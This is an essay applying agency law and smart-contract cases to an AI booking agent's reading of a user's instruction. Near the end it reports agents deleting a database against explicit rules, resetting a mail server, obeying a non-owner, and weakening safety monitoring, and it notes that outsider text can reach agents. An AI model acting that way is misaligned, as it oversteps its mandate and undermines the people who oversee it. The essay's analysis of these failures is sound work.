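The contrast between contracts and instructions is partly exaggerated. The investors in *ICS* did not negotiate their contract but signed a form that the compensation scheme had written, and Hoffmann still used their case to set out principles for all contracts. He based those principles on how people in ordinary life understand "any serious utterance", including an instruction.

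Courts have also long interpreted documents that one person makes alone. A will is the clearest example, since the beneficiaries need not agree to it. In *Marley v Rawlings* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that courts should interpret wills in broadly the same way as contracts, though legislation lets them hear evidence of what the testator intended if the wording is ambiguous. Courts have traditionally read powers of attorney strictly because they give one person control over another's property. When deciding whether a human agent had actual authority, courts already interpret the principal's orders objectively.

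These examples support the objective method but differ on how generously to apply it. The practice with powers of attorney suggests that an agent with access to the firm's card should not infer a power to open accounts from a request to book a room. The practice with wills suggests considering more evidence of what the writer meant, at least when the words are ambiguous. Considering that evidence is easier to justify for an instruction than for a contract, because the provider sells a service that is supposed to find out what the user wants and has little claim to benefit from the user's clumsy phrasing. Article 4.2 of the UNIDROIT Principles already partly does this by giving effect to any intention that the recipient could not have missed.

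Haste also weakens one of the usual arguments for reading instructions literally. Hoffmann explained the preference for natural meaning by observing that people do not readily assume linguistic mistakes, "particularly in formal documents". It is easier to assume a mistake in a message typed on a phone between meetings. But a principal who relies on context also has to accept any old messages and past bookings that favour the provider. For a claim as small as the firm's $42, an adjudicator might sensibly look only at the conversation, the settings and the last few similar bookings.

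## When is an agent excused for a reading its principal did not intend?

The firm in the hotel case has the better reading of both "refundable" and the $200 cap, but the agent may still be excused. Under agency law, if an instruction has two reasonable meanings and a human agent honestly acts on one of them, the agent has usually done their duty, even if the principal meant the other. After deciding what the firm's words meant, an adjudicator must therefore also ask whether a different understanding was reasonable when the agent made the booking.

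Of the firm's four complaints, the one about the loyalty scheme is the most awkward here, because the instruction doesn't mention the scheme, so there was no wording about it to misread.

### What authority covers besides the words

Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes its principal wants. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, the relevant belief is the one the agent holds when it acts. Section 2.02 defines the scope of this authority in three parts, which Open Casebook's teaching text *Agency* (2025) reproduces.

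Part (1) covers acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The firm designated booking a room and implied that the agent could pay for it. Incidental acts go a little further. In the casebook's example, someone who must drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf.

An incidental act can be authorized without being strictly necessary. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a case from a federal court in Texas in which a recruiter's authority to hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to deal with their housing and transport. It also gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that has to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. The ticket would help the agent get the ingredients,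 but no reasonable person would think the user wanted it to buy one.

Part (2) defines when an agent's interpretation is reasonable. As in article 4.2 of the UNIDROIT Principles, if the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning controls. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person would read the principal's words in context. That context includes any circumstances the agent has notice of and its fiduciary duty to put the principal's interests first. An agent therefore can't choose between two possible readings based on which suits it better.

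Part (3) applies a similar test to the principal's objectives. The agent's understanding of them has to fit what the principal communicated and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances in which the principal appointed the agent. When a firm sends someone to a conference, an agent can readily infer that the firm wants a room near the venue at a controlled cost, but less readily that it wants a continuing relationship with a hotel chain.

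In an example from Desai and Riedl, a manager hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The manager says it is urgent, then picks up the phone without saying how to send it. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to use FedEx, given the urgency and the lack of direction. They cite the *Restatement*'s commentary, under which a principal who leaves an agent wide discretion may regret the result but has to accept it if the agent acted reasonably.

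If all three services in the example guaranteed delivery by 9 a.m., the assistant's decision to pay FedEx twice the lowest price would be hard to reconcile with the duty to put the principal first. The choice is reasonable only if FedEx was more reliable or easier to reach, or if the assistant had no time to compare. An AI booking agent can compare prices in seconds, so it will often lack that last excuse.

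### Strict duties under English law

English law reaches similar results by a different route, which Lord Leggatt set out for a unanimous UK Supreme Court in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). In 2018 fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000 from her account to the United Arab Emirates. She argued that the bank should have refused to make the payments because it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The court held that the bank had no duty to refuse on those grounds where the customer herself had clearly authorised the payments.

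A bank that makes payments for a customer acts as the customer's agent, and English lawyers call the terms of its authority its mandate. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the bank's duty to comply with the mandate is strict. It cannot debit the customer's account for a payment it made without authority, and it must carry out a proper instruction promptly without judging whether the payment is wise.

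A bank can also break a strict duty by being too cautious. Leggatt cites a New Zealand case in which a bank refused a payment because it reasonably believed the payment would assist a breach of trust. The belief turned out to be wrong, and the customer's claim succeeded. An AI agent that declines or delays a clear instruction because something about it seems doubtful could face the same complaint.

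According to Leggatt, the duty to use reasonable care and skill applies only where the contract leaves the supplier some latitude in how to perform. For example, if a customer asks for a transfer but does not specify the method, the bank has to choose the method with reasonable care. Where the contract prescribes a result, failing to produce it is a breach, however careful the supplier was.

The hotel instruction contains both kinds of term. "No more than $200 a night" prescribes a result, while the agent uses its own judgment to choose among hotels that meet the conditions. An adjudicator who thought the cap clearly included the $25 fee would find a breach however carefully the agent had searched. Cases are harder when the principal thinks a limit was clear and the agent can show that it was not.

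### A short cargo of sugar

The leading authority on unclear instructions is the House of Lords' *Ireland v Livingston* (1872). Livingston, an English merchant, wrote to commission agents in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar within a price limit. He added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them get a suitable vessel. The agents could not find that much sugar within the limit, so they bought and shipped about 400 tons.

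Livingston refused the cargo. He read his letter as an order for a single shipment of roughly 450 to 550 tons. The agents read it as permission to buy what they could at the price and send it, with more to follow if the market allowed. The Queen's Bench agreed with the agents and the Exchequer Chamber with Livingston, but the House of Lords ruled for the agents.

If an order can be read in two ways, the principal cannot disown an agent who acted in good faith on one of those readings, because the principal could have written more clearly. Lord Chelmsford therefore did not need to decide that the agents' reading was the better one. The judges had disagreed about what the letter meant, which was good evidence that it was ambiguous.

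The rule can also help the outsider who dealt with the agent. In Bertram's *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921), a case from Ceylon, a London merchant telegraphed his agent to get a seller to renew an expired offer. The agent thought he was also supposed to accept the renewed offer, and he did. The court held the merchant to the contract and said that the seller as well as the agent could rely on the authority the telegram had conveyed. A reasonable reading of the instructions gave the agent actual authority, so the seller did not need apparent authority.

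*Majeed* is generous to the agent. Asking someone to renew an offer is different from agreeing to buy, and a cautious agent might have telegraphed back before committing the merchant. Applying the case to the hotel booking without qualification would authorise many overreaching acts.

It also matters who wrote the wording. In McAdam's *Kinnear v. Powell*, an 1893 New York case, a shipowner in London sued his brokers over a charter to carry a cargo to Bombay and Calcutta. The brokers had cabled him the terms, which included the phrase "sufficient cargo ballasting Calcutta". The owner took this to mean that only the 25,000 cases needed as ballast would go on to Calcutta, and that the rest would earn the higher Bombay freight. The brokers' charter instead let the charterers land as few as 25,000 cases at Bombay and send the rest to Calcutta at the lower rate.

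McAdam said that the brokers would have been safe if the ambiguous phrase had come from the owner's instructions, and cited *Ireland v Livingston*. But the brokers had written the phrase, so the owner argued that the court should read it in his favour. The brokers still won, because the court preferred their reading after looking at the whole exchange, though it called the question close. An AI agent that sends its user an ambiguous summary of a request is in the same position as the brokers.

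### When the agent should have asked

In *European Asian Bank v Punjab & Sind Bank*, Lord Justice Robert Goff accepted that agents may normally expect to act on their instructions without further inquiry. He added that where an ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", it may well be right to seek clarification first, if time permits, and he referred specifically to modern communications. By 1983 an agent could usually telephone the principal. Livingston's agents had to rely on letters, which took weeks to travel from Mauritius to England, and the sugar might no longer have been available when an answer arrived.

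An AI agent can usually send its principal a question in seconds, so it can rarely justify a guess by saying it had no means of asking. But the principal may be asleep or on a plane. Whether time permits asking therefore depends on how soon a person is likely to answer and on what will happen in the meantime. An agent has time to ask about a hotel room it can hold for an hour, but may not have time to ask about the last seat on a flight.

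An agent should sometimes suspect a mistake even when an instruction is clear. Leggatt discusses *Hilton v Westminster Bank* (1926), in which a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque. The telegram gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal thought the bank should have asked the customer about the mismatch. The House of Lords disagreed about the facts but did not doubt that the bank owed a duty of care. An AI agent would face a similar situation if a user asked for a room "for the conference, 3 to 6 June" when the firm's calendar showed the conference in July.

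An agent may also have to check who is giving the instruction. English courts have held that if a bank has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer's representative is defrauding the customer, it must not follow the representative's payment order without inquiry. Leggatt explains that this inquiry protects the customer from payments it never authorised. AI agents face a related problem, because text from outsiders can reach them through the same channel as their principal's instructions.

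Asking the principal does not correct a mistake that the principal shares. Barclays called Mrs Philipp before each transfer, and she confirmed both. The duty to ask is meant to resolve doubt about what the principal wants, so the agent can rely on the principal's informed answer.

### Three tests for the loyalty membership

These authorities suggest three tests that an adjudicator could use:

- **Strict compliance:** the agent broke its mandate if what it did differs from what the mandate required or allowed, however reasonable the mistake.
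- **Reasonable reading:** the agent has an excuse if it honestly acted on a meaning that a reasonable person in its position could have given the instruction.
- **Reasonable reading plus a duty to ask:** the same excuse applies, but the agent loses it if the doubt was plain and there was time to ask.

Under strict compliance, the loyalty membership looks like a breach. The firm asked for a room, and the agent also opened an account with the hotel. Even a strict test has to allow the small steps that any booking involves, but joining the scheme was not one of them. If the firm had a standing ban on opening new accounts, this would be the right test, and the adjudicator could find a breach without further inquiry.

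Under the reasonable-reading test, the result depends on the hotel's ordinary rate. If that rate was $199, joining saved the firm $30 over three nights, but the agent could have kept the room rate under $200 without joining. If it was $209, joining was the only way to book that hotel at a room rate within the limit, and the act looks more like the recruiter's arrangements for workers' housing.

The membership's terms then matter. Open Casebook gives the example of Adam, who has authority to buy some books for Paul. The seller's contract contains a clause that sends Paul's unrelated claims against the seller, for bullying him at school, to arbitration. Adam has no authority to give up Paul's right to a trial on those claims. The casebook draws the last version of its example from a 2018 case in which a lawyer who handled a client's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in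 a hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it.

By the same reasoning, the booking agent could probably accept the ordinary terms of the hotel room, such as a check-in time. A discount alone would not entitle it to accept terms that govern the firm's disputes over future stays or let the hotel chain share an employee's travel data with advertisers. An adjudicator should therefore read the membership terms before deciding whether joining was incidental.

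Most of the remaining cases depend on whether the agent should have asked first. The instruction did not cover the box offering a lower price to members, and a single message would have resolved the question ("The hotel charges $10 less a night if you join its free scheme. Should I?"). Asking about every box would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so the duty to ask should be limited to choices that outlast the task, give away a right, disclose information or cost more than the user would expect. The agent might not need to ask about a membership that the firm could cancel and that required only a business email address, but it would need to ask about one with an arbitration clause.

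The analysis would change if the provider benefited from the membership. The *Restatement* bars a human agent from taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with what it does for its principal. The principal can consent, but only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the material facts. If the hotel chain paid the provider for each new member, the provider should not be able to rely on the reading that joining was incidental. The principal can consent in advance to a type of transaction, so a clearly explained setting that allows free memberships and discloses any commission would solve much of this problem.

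A provider could plausibly argue that "$200 a night" referred to the room rate, and under *Ireland v Livingston* that might be enough to defeat the firm's $42 claim over the fee. But the third test also weighs against this defence, because the compulsory fee brought the total above the firm's figure and the agent could have asked whether that mattered before it paid. The firm has an easier case on the credit-only refund, since hotel credit is a strained reading of "refundable".

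The third test is the best default for AI agents, though strict compliance should still govern limits that the principal has made clear. *Ireland v Livingston* put the whole risk of bad drafting on the principal, which made sense when asking for clarification was slow. When asking is quick, an agent that noticed the ambiguity and didn't ask has a weaker claim to protection.

### Does the analogy with human agents hold?

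All these rules were developed for people, and it is not obvious that they should apply to software. Zefang (Jeff) Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes the position in US agency law that computer programs "are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, a program cannot hold authority or exceed it. The hotel booking is then the firm's own act, as it is under the UNCITRAL model law, and the question of whether the software had an excuse does not arise.

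That does not settle whether the provider supplied the service it promised, which is the question a misreading affects. Wu concludes that it is the provider behind the program that can hold authority and exceed it.

Wu developed this argument for a different question, whether an AI agent's access to a website breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit vacated Amazon's preliminary injunction in August 2026. It reasoned that the user was accessing Amazon's computers with the software's help, because the software ran in a browser on the user's own machine. Wu thinks a distinction based on where the software runs will not last, since more agents now run on their providers' servers. He proposes presuming that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's permission to enter, unless the platform shows that the access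 served the provider's own ends.

Wu takes the limit on that permission from § 2.02, so the permission covers only the task and what is necessary or incidental to it. Wu's test identifies whom the agent was working for, but it does not show whether the agent did the task properly. An agent that books the wrong weekend is still working for its user. For a complaint about the mandate, the test is most useful where the provider had something to gain, such as a commission on memberships.

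Desai and Riedl are more cautious about applying agency law directly, because rules that rely on consent and penalties do not work on software. They instead use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, which engineers can address by other means, such as controlling APIs (the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another). A seller's API can limit what an agent can order, whatever the model generates.

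*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, raises a more fundamental objection. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but a model trainer, a hosting company, an application developer and a user may all shape what an AI agent does, and the user cannot see most of the others' influence. The paper also argues that the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience all assume that an agent can recognise the limits of its knowledge and choose to consult its principal. A human agent has its own reasons to do this, such as protecting its reputation, but somebody else has to build that caution into an AI agent beforehand.

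*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of this argument, also rejects the idea that an AI system could be a subagent, someone an agent appoints to do part of its work, because a subagent has to answer personally to the principal. The remaining possibility is that the service provider is the agent and takes full responsibility for what its software does. The paper warns that this may help users less than it seems, since providers can use their terms of service to limit what users can recover.

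These are strong objections to the idea that legal duties will discipline a model, but weaker objections to using the same duties to measure what a model did. The adjudicator in the hotel case needs a standard for deciding whether the provider's service fell short, and § 2.02 supplies a usable one even if the threat of liability doesn't affect how the software behaves.

In England, part of that standard applies even without an agency relationship, because Leggatt bases the bank's duty of care and skill on a term that legislation implies into contracts for services generally. If a court treated an AI agent subscription as a service, the provider would owe reasonable care wherever the user's instruction left it latitude, and the court would not need to decide whether software can be an agent. But the excuse in *Ireland v Livingston* is a rule of agency law, so a provider that denies being anyone's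 agent would probably have some trouble claiming it.

### Whose reasonableness counts?

Section 2.02 refers to "a reasonable person in the agent's position". An adjudicator applying this standard to an AI agent could compare the software with a careful human doing the same job, with other AI models, or with a provider that took reasonable care in designing and testing its product.

Cheong and colleagues point out that there is no accepted baseline for judging an agent against other models. Licensing, professional codes and decades of malpractice cases have given courts an idea of a competent surgeon or broker, but benchmarks for AI agents rank models against one another without setting an acceptable level of error. Judging an agent this way seems fair to providers because it does not require more than the technology can deliver, but it would also excuse mistakes that all models make. For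 example, if every leading model joined loyalty schemes without asking, doing so would count as reasonable.

Judging the provider's conduct makes sense in a negligence claim. A provider that tested its agent on thousands of bookings and made it pause before opening accounts has a better defence than one that did neither. But this approach is expensive and shifts attention from the firm's instruction to the provider's engineering records. It would also leave some users without a remedy for plain errors, since careful engineering does not prevent all of them.

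The best way to judge whether an agent broke its mandate is still to compare it with a careful human who has the same access. Users write instructions as they would to a person, and an adjudicator can judge what a competent booker would have understood. Desai and Riedl note that agents with special skills or knowledge must act with the care that fits that skill or knowledge, and *Agents Aren't Agents* applies a similar point to providers that advertise their products as able to handle complex tasks. The provider's own care can matter later, when the adjudicator decides whether the provider owes damages.

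The requirement of honesty is harder to apply to an AI agent. *Ireland v Livingston* protects an agent who acted in good faith, and the test in § 2.02 depends on what the agent understood when it decided how to act. People disagree about whether a model has beliefs in that sense, and its reasoning trace may not reflect how it reached a decision. An adjudicator could reasonably set the question aside if the misreading benefited nobody. It should examine the question more closely if the provider gained from the misreading, and should not accept a reading that the provider's lawyers came up with after the complaint.

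A duty to ask is only useful if agents can tell when they need to ask. Cheong and colleagues collect several results that give reason to doubt they can. In a 2026 evaluation of 14 frontier agents, Rabanser and colleagues found that 18 months of gains in accuracy had not brought similar gains in reliability. In some cases, larger models had become worse at telling which tasks they could solve. Qi and colleagues (2025) found that models followed instructions much less well when working as agents.

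Shapira and colleagues (2026) describe a failure more directly related to the duty to ask. Someone other than an agent's owner asked it to do something with the owner's files. The agent recognised that it should consult the owner first, but complied anyway. A human agent who did that would have no excuse under any version of the duty.

These studies do not report how often agents ask for clarification. To measure this, a tester would give agents tasks with a material detail missing and count how many asked before acting. The tester would also need a matched set of clear tasks, because an agent that asks about everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Models have improved quickly, so older failures may overstate how often current agents go wrong.

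Desai and Riedl are more hopeful about the related duty to inform the principal. They argue that designers can require software to do this and leave it little room to disobey, whereas a human can keep quiet. This is convincing for events that designers can name in advance. For example, the booking program can block any new account until the user clicks "yes", whatever the model recommends. But it can't ask about an unforeseen ambiguity, such as whether "refundable" includes credit, unless the model first detects it.

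### Two events from 2026

The database deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 fails all three tests. It fails strict compliance simply because the agent broke the company's explicit safety rules.

The provider might argue that the agent mistook the storage volume for part of its test environment. Even if it did, the mistake would have to be reasonable to excuse the agent. A careful engineer would not take an access token from an unrelated file and use it to delete a volume without first checking what was on it. The deletion was also not incidental to the task. Shapira and colleagues report a similarly disproportionate action by an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email.

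Nothing in the published account suggests that the deletion was urgent, so the agent had time to ask. The PocketOS case also shows why other models' behavior is a poor standard for judging an agent. If several competing agents would also have deleted the volume, that would be alarming, but it would not make the deletion reasonable.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. No careful human would infer that permission from an ordinary request to complete a task.

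## Can a mandate be written so exactly that nobody has to interpret it?

A principal could replace the sentence about the hotel with limits that a computer checks before the agent pays, rather than argue afterwards about what the sentence meant. Programmers have tried to do the same with contracts since the 1990s, and their experience shows which disputes exact drafting can prevent.

### From vending machines to "code is law"

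Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who named the idea, defined a smart contract in *Smart Contracts* (1996) as a set of promises in digital form, including the protocols through which the parties perform them. His simplest example was a vending machine, which takes coins, gives out the product and change, and holds too little money to be worth breaking into. He wanted to build larger contracts into hardware and software in the same way, so that breaking them would be expensive.

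Szabo still expected parties to disagree and to call on arbitrators when they did. He wanted each party to be able to prove to an arbitrator whether the other had performed. In *Smart Contracts Glossary* (1995), he added that good records should help an arbitrator tell a deliberate violation from an honest error.

The term now usually means a program that moves assets automatically when its conditions are met and runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Some users of these programs adopted the slogan "code is law", meaning that whatever the program does is what the parties agreed to. *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026) describes how far this had drifted from Szabo's idea. Every computer on a blockchain has to reach the same result, so its programs can't apply standards that require judgment, such as good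 faith or reasonableness. McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association and has an interest in contracts that need arbitrators, but the paper's account of Szabo matches what Szabo wrote.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016. According to Morris (2016), someone took more than $60 million of it, about a third, in June.

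The attacker used a function that let investors leave by splitting their share off into a new "child DAO". The function sent a departing investor's ether (Ethereum's currency) before updating the investor's balance (Osterrieder, 2025). The attacker received the ether through a program that ran whenever money arrived and called the split function again. Because the balance had not yet changed, the fund paid again. Someone with a balance of 100 ether could collect 1,000 by calling the function ten times. Updating the balance before sending the money would have prevented this.

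An open letter soon appeared, supposedly from the attacker, whose writer claimed to have "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether. CryptoCoinsNews quotes the writer's argument that this used an "explicitly coded feature as per the smart contract terms". The letter may be a fake, since Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin thought its signature looked "shady". The writer also explained that the feature was meant to encourage people to create child DAOs, and cited a law firm's advice on US law, though neither point would have mattered if code really were law.

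The attacker could not withdraw the money from the child DAO for 27 days. The Ethereum Foundation (2016) proposed a "soft fork", a rule change that would make the network refuse to process the withdrawal. Developers dropped it after finding that it would expose the network to a different attack. Meanwhile, volunteers used the same flaw to move about 8.1 million ether to safety, according to BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”*, which left the attacker with about 3.6 million.

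The community then adopted a "hard fork", which rewrote the ledger. Fortune (2016) reports that the fork recovered about 12 million ether, roughly what the attacker and the rescuers held together. Investors could exchange every 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether, which was the original price according to the AI Incident Database.

Supporters of reversing the withdrawal argued that people had put money into a fund, not offered a prize for finding a bug in it. The network could also still recover the money. The main objection, in Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), was that contracts people can reverse are no better than paper ones. IBTimes UK reports that the letter called a fork a "seizure" of ether that its author had claimed legally. According to Fortune, other opponents pointed out that influential supporters of the fork had invested in The DAO and would get their money back.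 Some opponents kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's holdings remained largely intact.

The complaint about self-interest is the most serious one for anyone designing a way to settle disputes. The people who ran the network chose between two outcomes, and some of them had money at stake. Nobody neutral ruled on what the split function allowed. Later blockchain projects tried to provide neutral rulings through online juries.

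### Trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether a contract formed by two programs could stand when the price was absurd.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed about 98% of the orders that kept its market supplied. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders, so the stock of orders slowly ran down. On 19 April its system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

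That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software worked out its prices from other orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had given the software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether to use when it found too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for about 3,092 bitcoin. The ether was worth around 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

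Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine had also posted a clause that let it cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", which would have covered this case. But it put the clause in a separate risk statement and didn't give users enough notice, so the court held that the clause was not part of the contract.

Quoine then argued that the customers had made a mistake that cancelled the contracts. Under Singapore law, this defence requires one party to be mistaken about a fundamental term. The other party must have known of the mistake, or should have known of it and behaved unconscionably. The majority of four thought the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work, which was not a mistake about any term.

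Even if there had been a relevant mistake, its effect would have depended on what B2C2 knew, and nobody there had been aware of the trades as they happened. The software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so what it did could only reflect choices Boonen had made. The majority therefore examined his state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to profit from such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract.

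Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought the majority's approach would require a programmer to have "prophetic foresight" of the error before a court could give relief. He preferred to ask what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen's own answer was clear from his email to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and he would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm a third party. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a chance to review each deal, and that the email showed only what Boonen thought afterwards.

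Mance's question is more useful for a complaint about an AI agent. The majority's method depends on deterministic software, where a person has decided in advance how the program responds to each input. Nobody at the provider chose the hotel in the firm's case, so an adjudicator would learn little about that booking from the developers' intentions. The adjudicator can still ask what a competent booker would have thought on seeing the booking.

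The exchange's system had an exact instruction to buy at the best available price, and it did so. The instruction failed because nobody had imagined a market in which the best available price was far too high. A ceiling of even 1 bitcoin per ether would have blocked all 13 trades.

### Reading code as a person would

If code can contain the terms of a contract, courts need a way to interpret it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a test in *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021). A court should ask what the code would mean to a "reasonable coder", a reasonable person who knows the programming language, and in particular what it appeared to instruct the computer to do. The Commission describes this as an incremental development of the ordinary objective approach to interpreting contracts (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021).

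The Commission rejected the alternative of running the code and treating the result as its meaning, because a program may do something its authors did not expect, and running it shows nothing about what they agreed. In the Commission's example, a program should send 10 ether from Bob to Alice every week, but an unforeseen upgrade to the programming language makes it send 5 in the third week. If the code means whatever it does, Alice has no complaint. Under the reasonable-coder test, she can argue that Bob owed her 10, and Bob can argue that he promised 10 only while the platform worked normally. The test would not apply to terms found only in machine code that no human can read, because running that code is the only way to find out what it means.

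The DAO would have been a harder case, because its flaw was in the source code. An expert who knows about the attack can see that the program pays before it updates the balance. But according to Hacking Distributed, the designer of the programming language had reviewed the code beforehand, and it still was not secure. A reasonable coder might well have read the split function as letting each investor collect a share only once. Both sides could have called experts, and a judge would have had to interpret the code.

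The Commission also discusses a tax case, *HMRC v Tooth* (2021). Mr Tooth had entered a loss in the wrong box of his tax return and explained this in a comments space that the tax authority's computers could not read. The authority argued that the entry should therefore be read without the explanation. The UK Supreme Court disagreed and said that a recipient's choice to have an English document machine-read "cannot alter its meaning". By the same reasoning, the firm's sentence about the hotel means the same whether a person or a language model reads it.

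The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills warns that the reasonable-coder test may cause particular problems for consumer contracts. Most consumers cannot read code, nor can most small firms that book hotels. If software turns a user's plain English into code that the user never sees, an adjudicator should treat the English as the mandate and the code as the provider's attempt to carry it out.

### What a signed mandate contains

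Several projects now express an agent's authority in machine-readable form and sign it cryptographically, so that later changes can be detected. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this for purchases. Its documentation calls for "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent", on the grounds that interpreting a language model's ambiguous output is not enough to establish trust.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two linked records. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for the goods. These replaced the Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates of version 0.1, according to FARIGATE, a vendor whose software checks the records.

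Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate covers one specific purchase, and if the user is present, they see and approve it directly. If the user is away, they approve in advance an open mandate that constrains what the agent may buy. The agent then signs the closed mandate with its own key, and the companies that receive it check it against those constraints.

The records include several fields that matter in a dispute:

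- a label for the type and version of the mandate;
- the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use an open mandate;
- an expiry time, which should be as short as the task allows;
- a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, a kind of digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the basket; and
- the constraints themselves.

The protocol could change the hotel's legal position. If the firm's $200 cap is in the open Checkout Mandate, the hotel's system has to check the booking against it. A hotel that received the cap and still sold a room above it would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. If the cap is only in the Payment Mandate, the firm's payment provider checks it and the hotel may never see it.

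AP2 still requires interpretation. The shopping agent works out what the user wants and then fills in the mandates. The specification leaves open how the agent works this out, so a language model may decide what "refundable" means before anybody signs. The user can catch an error on the approval screen, which must run on ordinary code rather than a language model, but only if the screen shows the detail that later matters.

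*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) goes further and applies signed limits to any tool an agent uses. Mandato is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call. Each mandate has eight fields. The program is still being built, and Racioppi reports a plan for testing it but no results.

| Field | What it records | Possible entry in the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier | A reference number |
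| P | The principal | The firm |
| A | The agent, including its key and model version | The booking agent |
| Σ | The tools it may use, and on what terms | Book a room at $200 a night or less |
| Γ | Conditions such as time of day or purpose | The conference trip only |
| V | The period of validity | Until the conference opens |
| D | Whether it may delegate to other agents | No |
| σ<sub>P</sub> | The principal's signature | The firm's digital signature |

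Each grant in Σ specifies a tool, the values the agent may enter, and whether the call can go ahead automatically, needs a person's confirmation, or is forbidden. It can also set a quota, such as a maximum total payment. The limits use a deliberately small language of equalities, lists, numeric ranges, text prefixes, and the presence or absence of a value. Mandato makes the decision without a language model. It refuses a call if no grant covers it, the mandate has expired, or the signature fails, which engineers call "deny by default".

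Even this rule needs interpretation if, for example, one grant lets the agent book any hotel on an approved site and another forbids a particular chain. Under Racioppi's formula, Mandato permits a call if any matching grant allows it automatically, so the general permission would override the specific ban. But his description of the third category as "denied outright" suggests that the ban should win, as does the ordinary legal rule that specific provisions prevail over general ones.

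### The $200 cap as a check

To turn "no more than $200 a night" into a check, the drafter has to choose which number to compare with the limit. Four reasonable choices give different results for the same booking.

| Check | Value in the hotel case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| room rate per night ≤ 200 | 189 | Pass |
| room rate + compulsory fees per night ≤ 200 | 214 | Fail |
| amount charged at booking ≤ 600 | 567, if the guest pays the fee at the hotel | Pass |
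| total cost of the stay ≤ 600 | 642 | Fail |

Each check is exact, and the computer will apply it the same way every time. The second and fourth settle the fee question in the firm's favour, but only a drafter who had thought about compulsory fees would have chosen them. That drafter could have settled the question just as well by typing "including all fees" in the original instruction. A drafter who had never heard of such fees might easily choose the first check, and the computer would then approve the booking that the firm complains about.

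The two checks on the whole stay can also give different results from the nightly checks. Three nights at $180, $180 and $230 cost $590, which is within a $600 limit on the total, but one night is over $200. Someone still has to decide whether the firm meant to limit the price of each night or the average price.

Writing the check has one advantage over writing the sentence. A form with separate fields for "room rate" and "total price including fees" makes the user notice the difference. But if the agent picks the field, the ambiguity remains and is harder to see. An adjudicator would then have to decide whether the agent chose the right field, which is the original dispute about what "$200 a night" meant.

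The check also needs reliable data. If the hotel's system leaves the $25 fee out of the checkout, the checkout shows only $189 and passes even the second check. The signature proves that nobody altered the checkout afterwards, but not that it listed every charge.

### Why "walking distance" is harder

A drafter could replace "walking distance" with "no more than 1.5 km", and the agent would have to reject the hotel at 2.1 km. That would prevent this dispute, but it would also change the instruction. A hotel 1.6 km away along a flat riverside path might suit the traveller well, while one 1.4 km away across a motorway would not. The firm used a vague phrase because it wanted the agent to consider such things.

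More detail helps only up to a point. The drafter could specify the walking route instead of a straight line, measure to the entrance the delegates use, and set a limit in minutes. The right number of minutes would still depend on the weather, the luggage, the time of the last session and the traveller's health. A price cap is easier to write because the parties already measure what they care about in dollars. Kilometres are only a proxy for what the firm cares about, which is whether its employee can comfortably walk.

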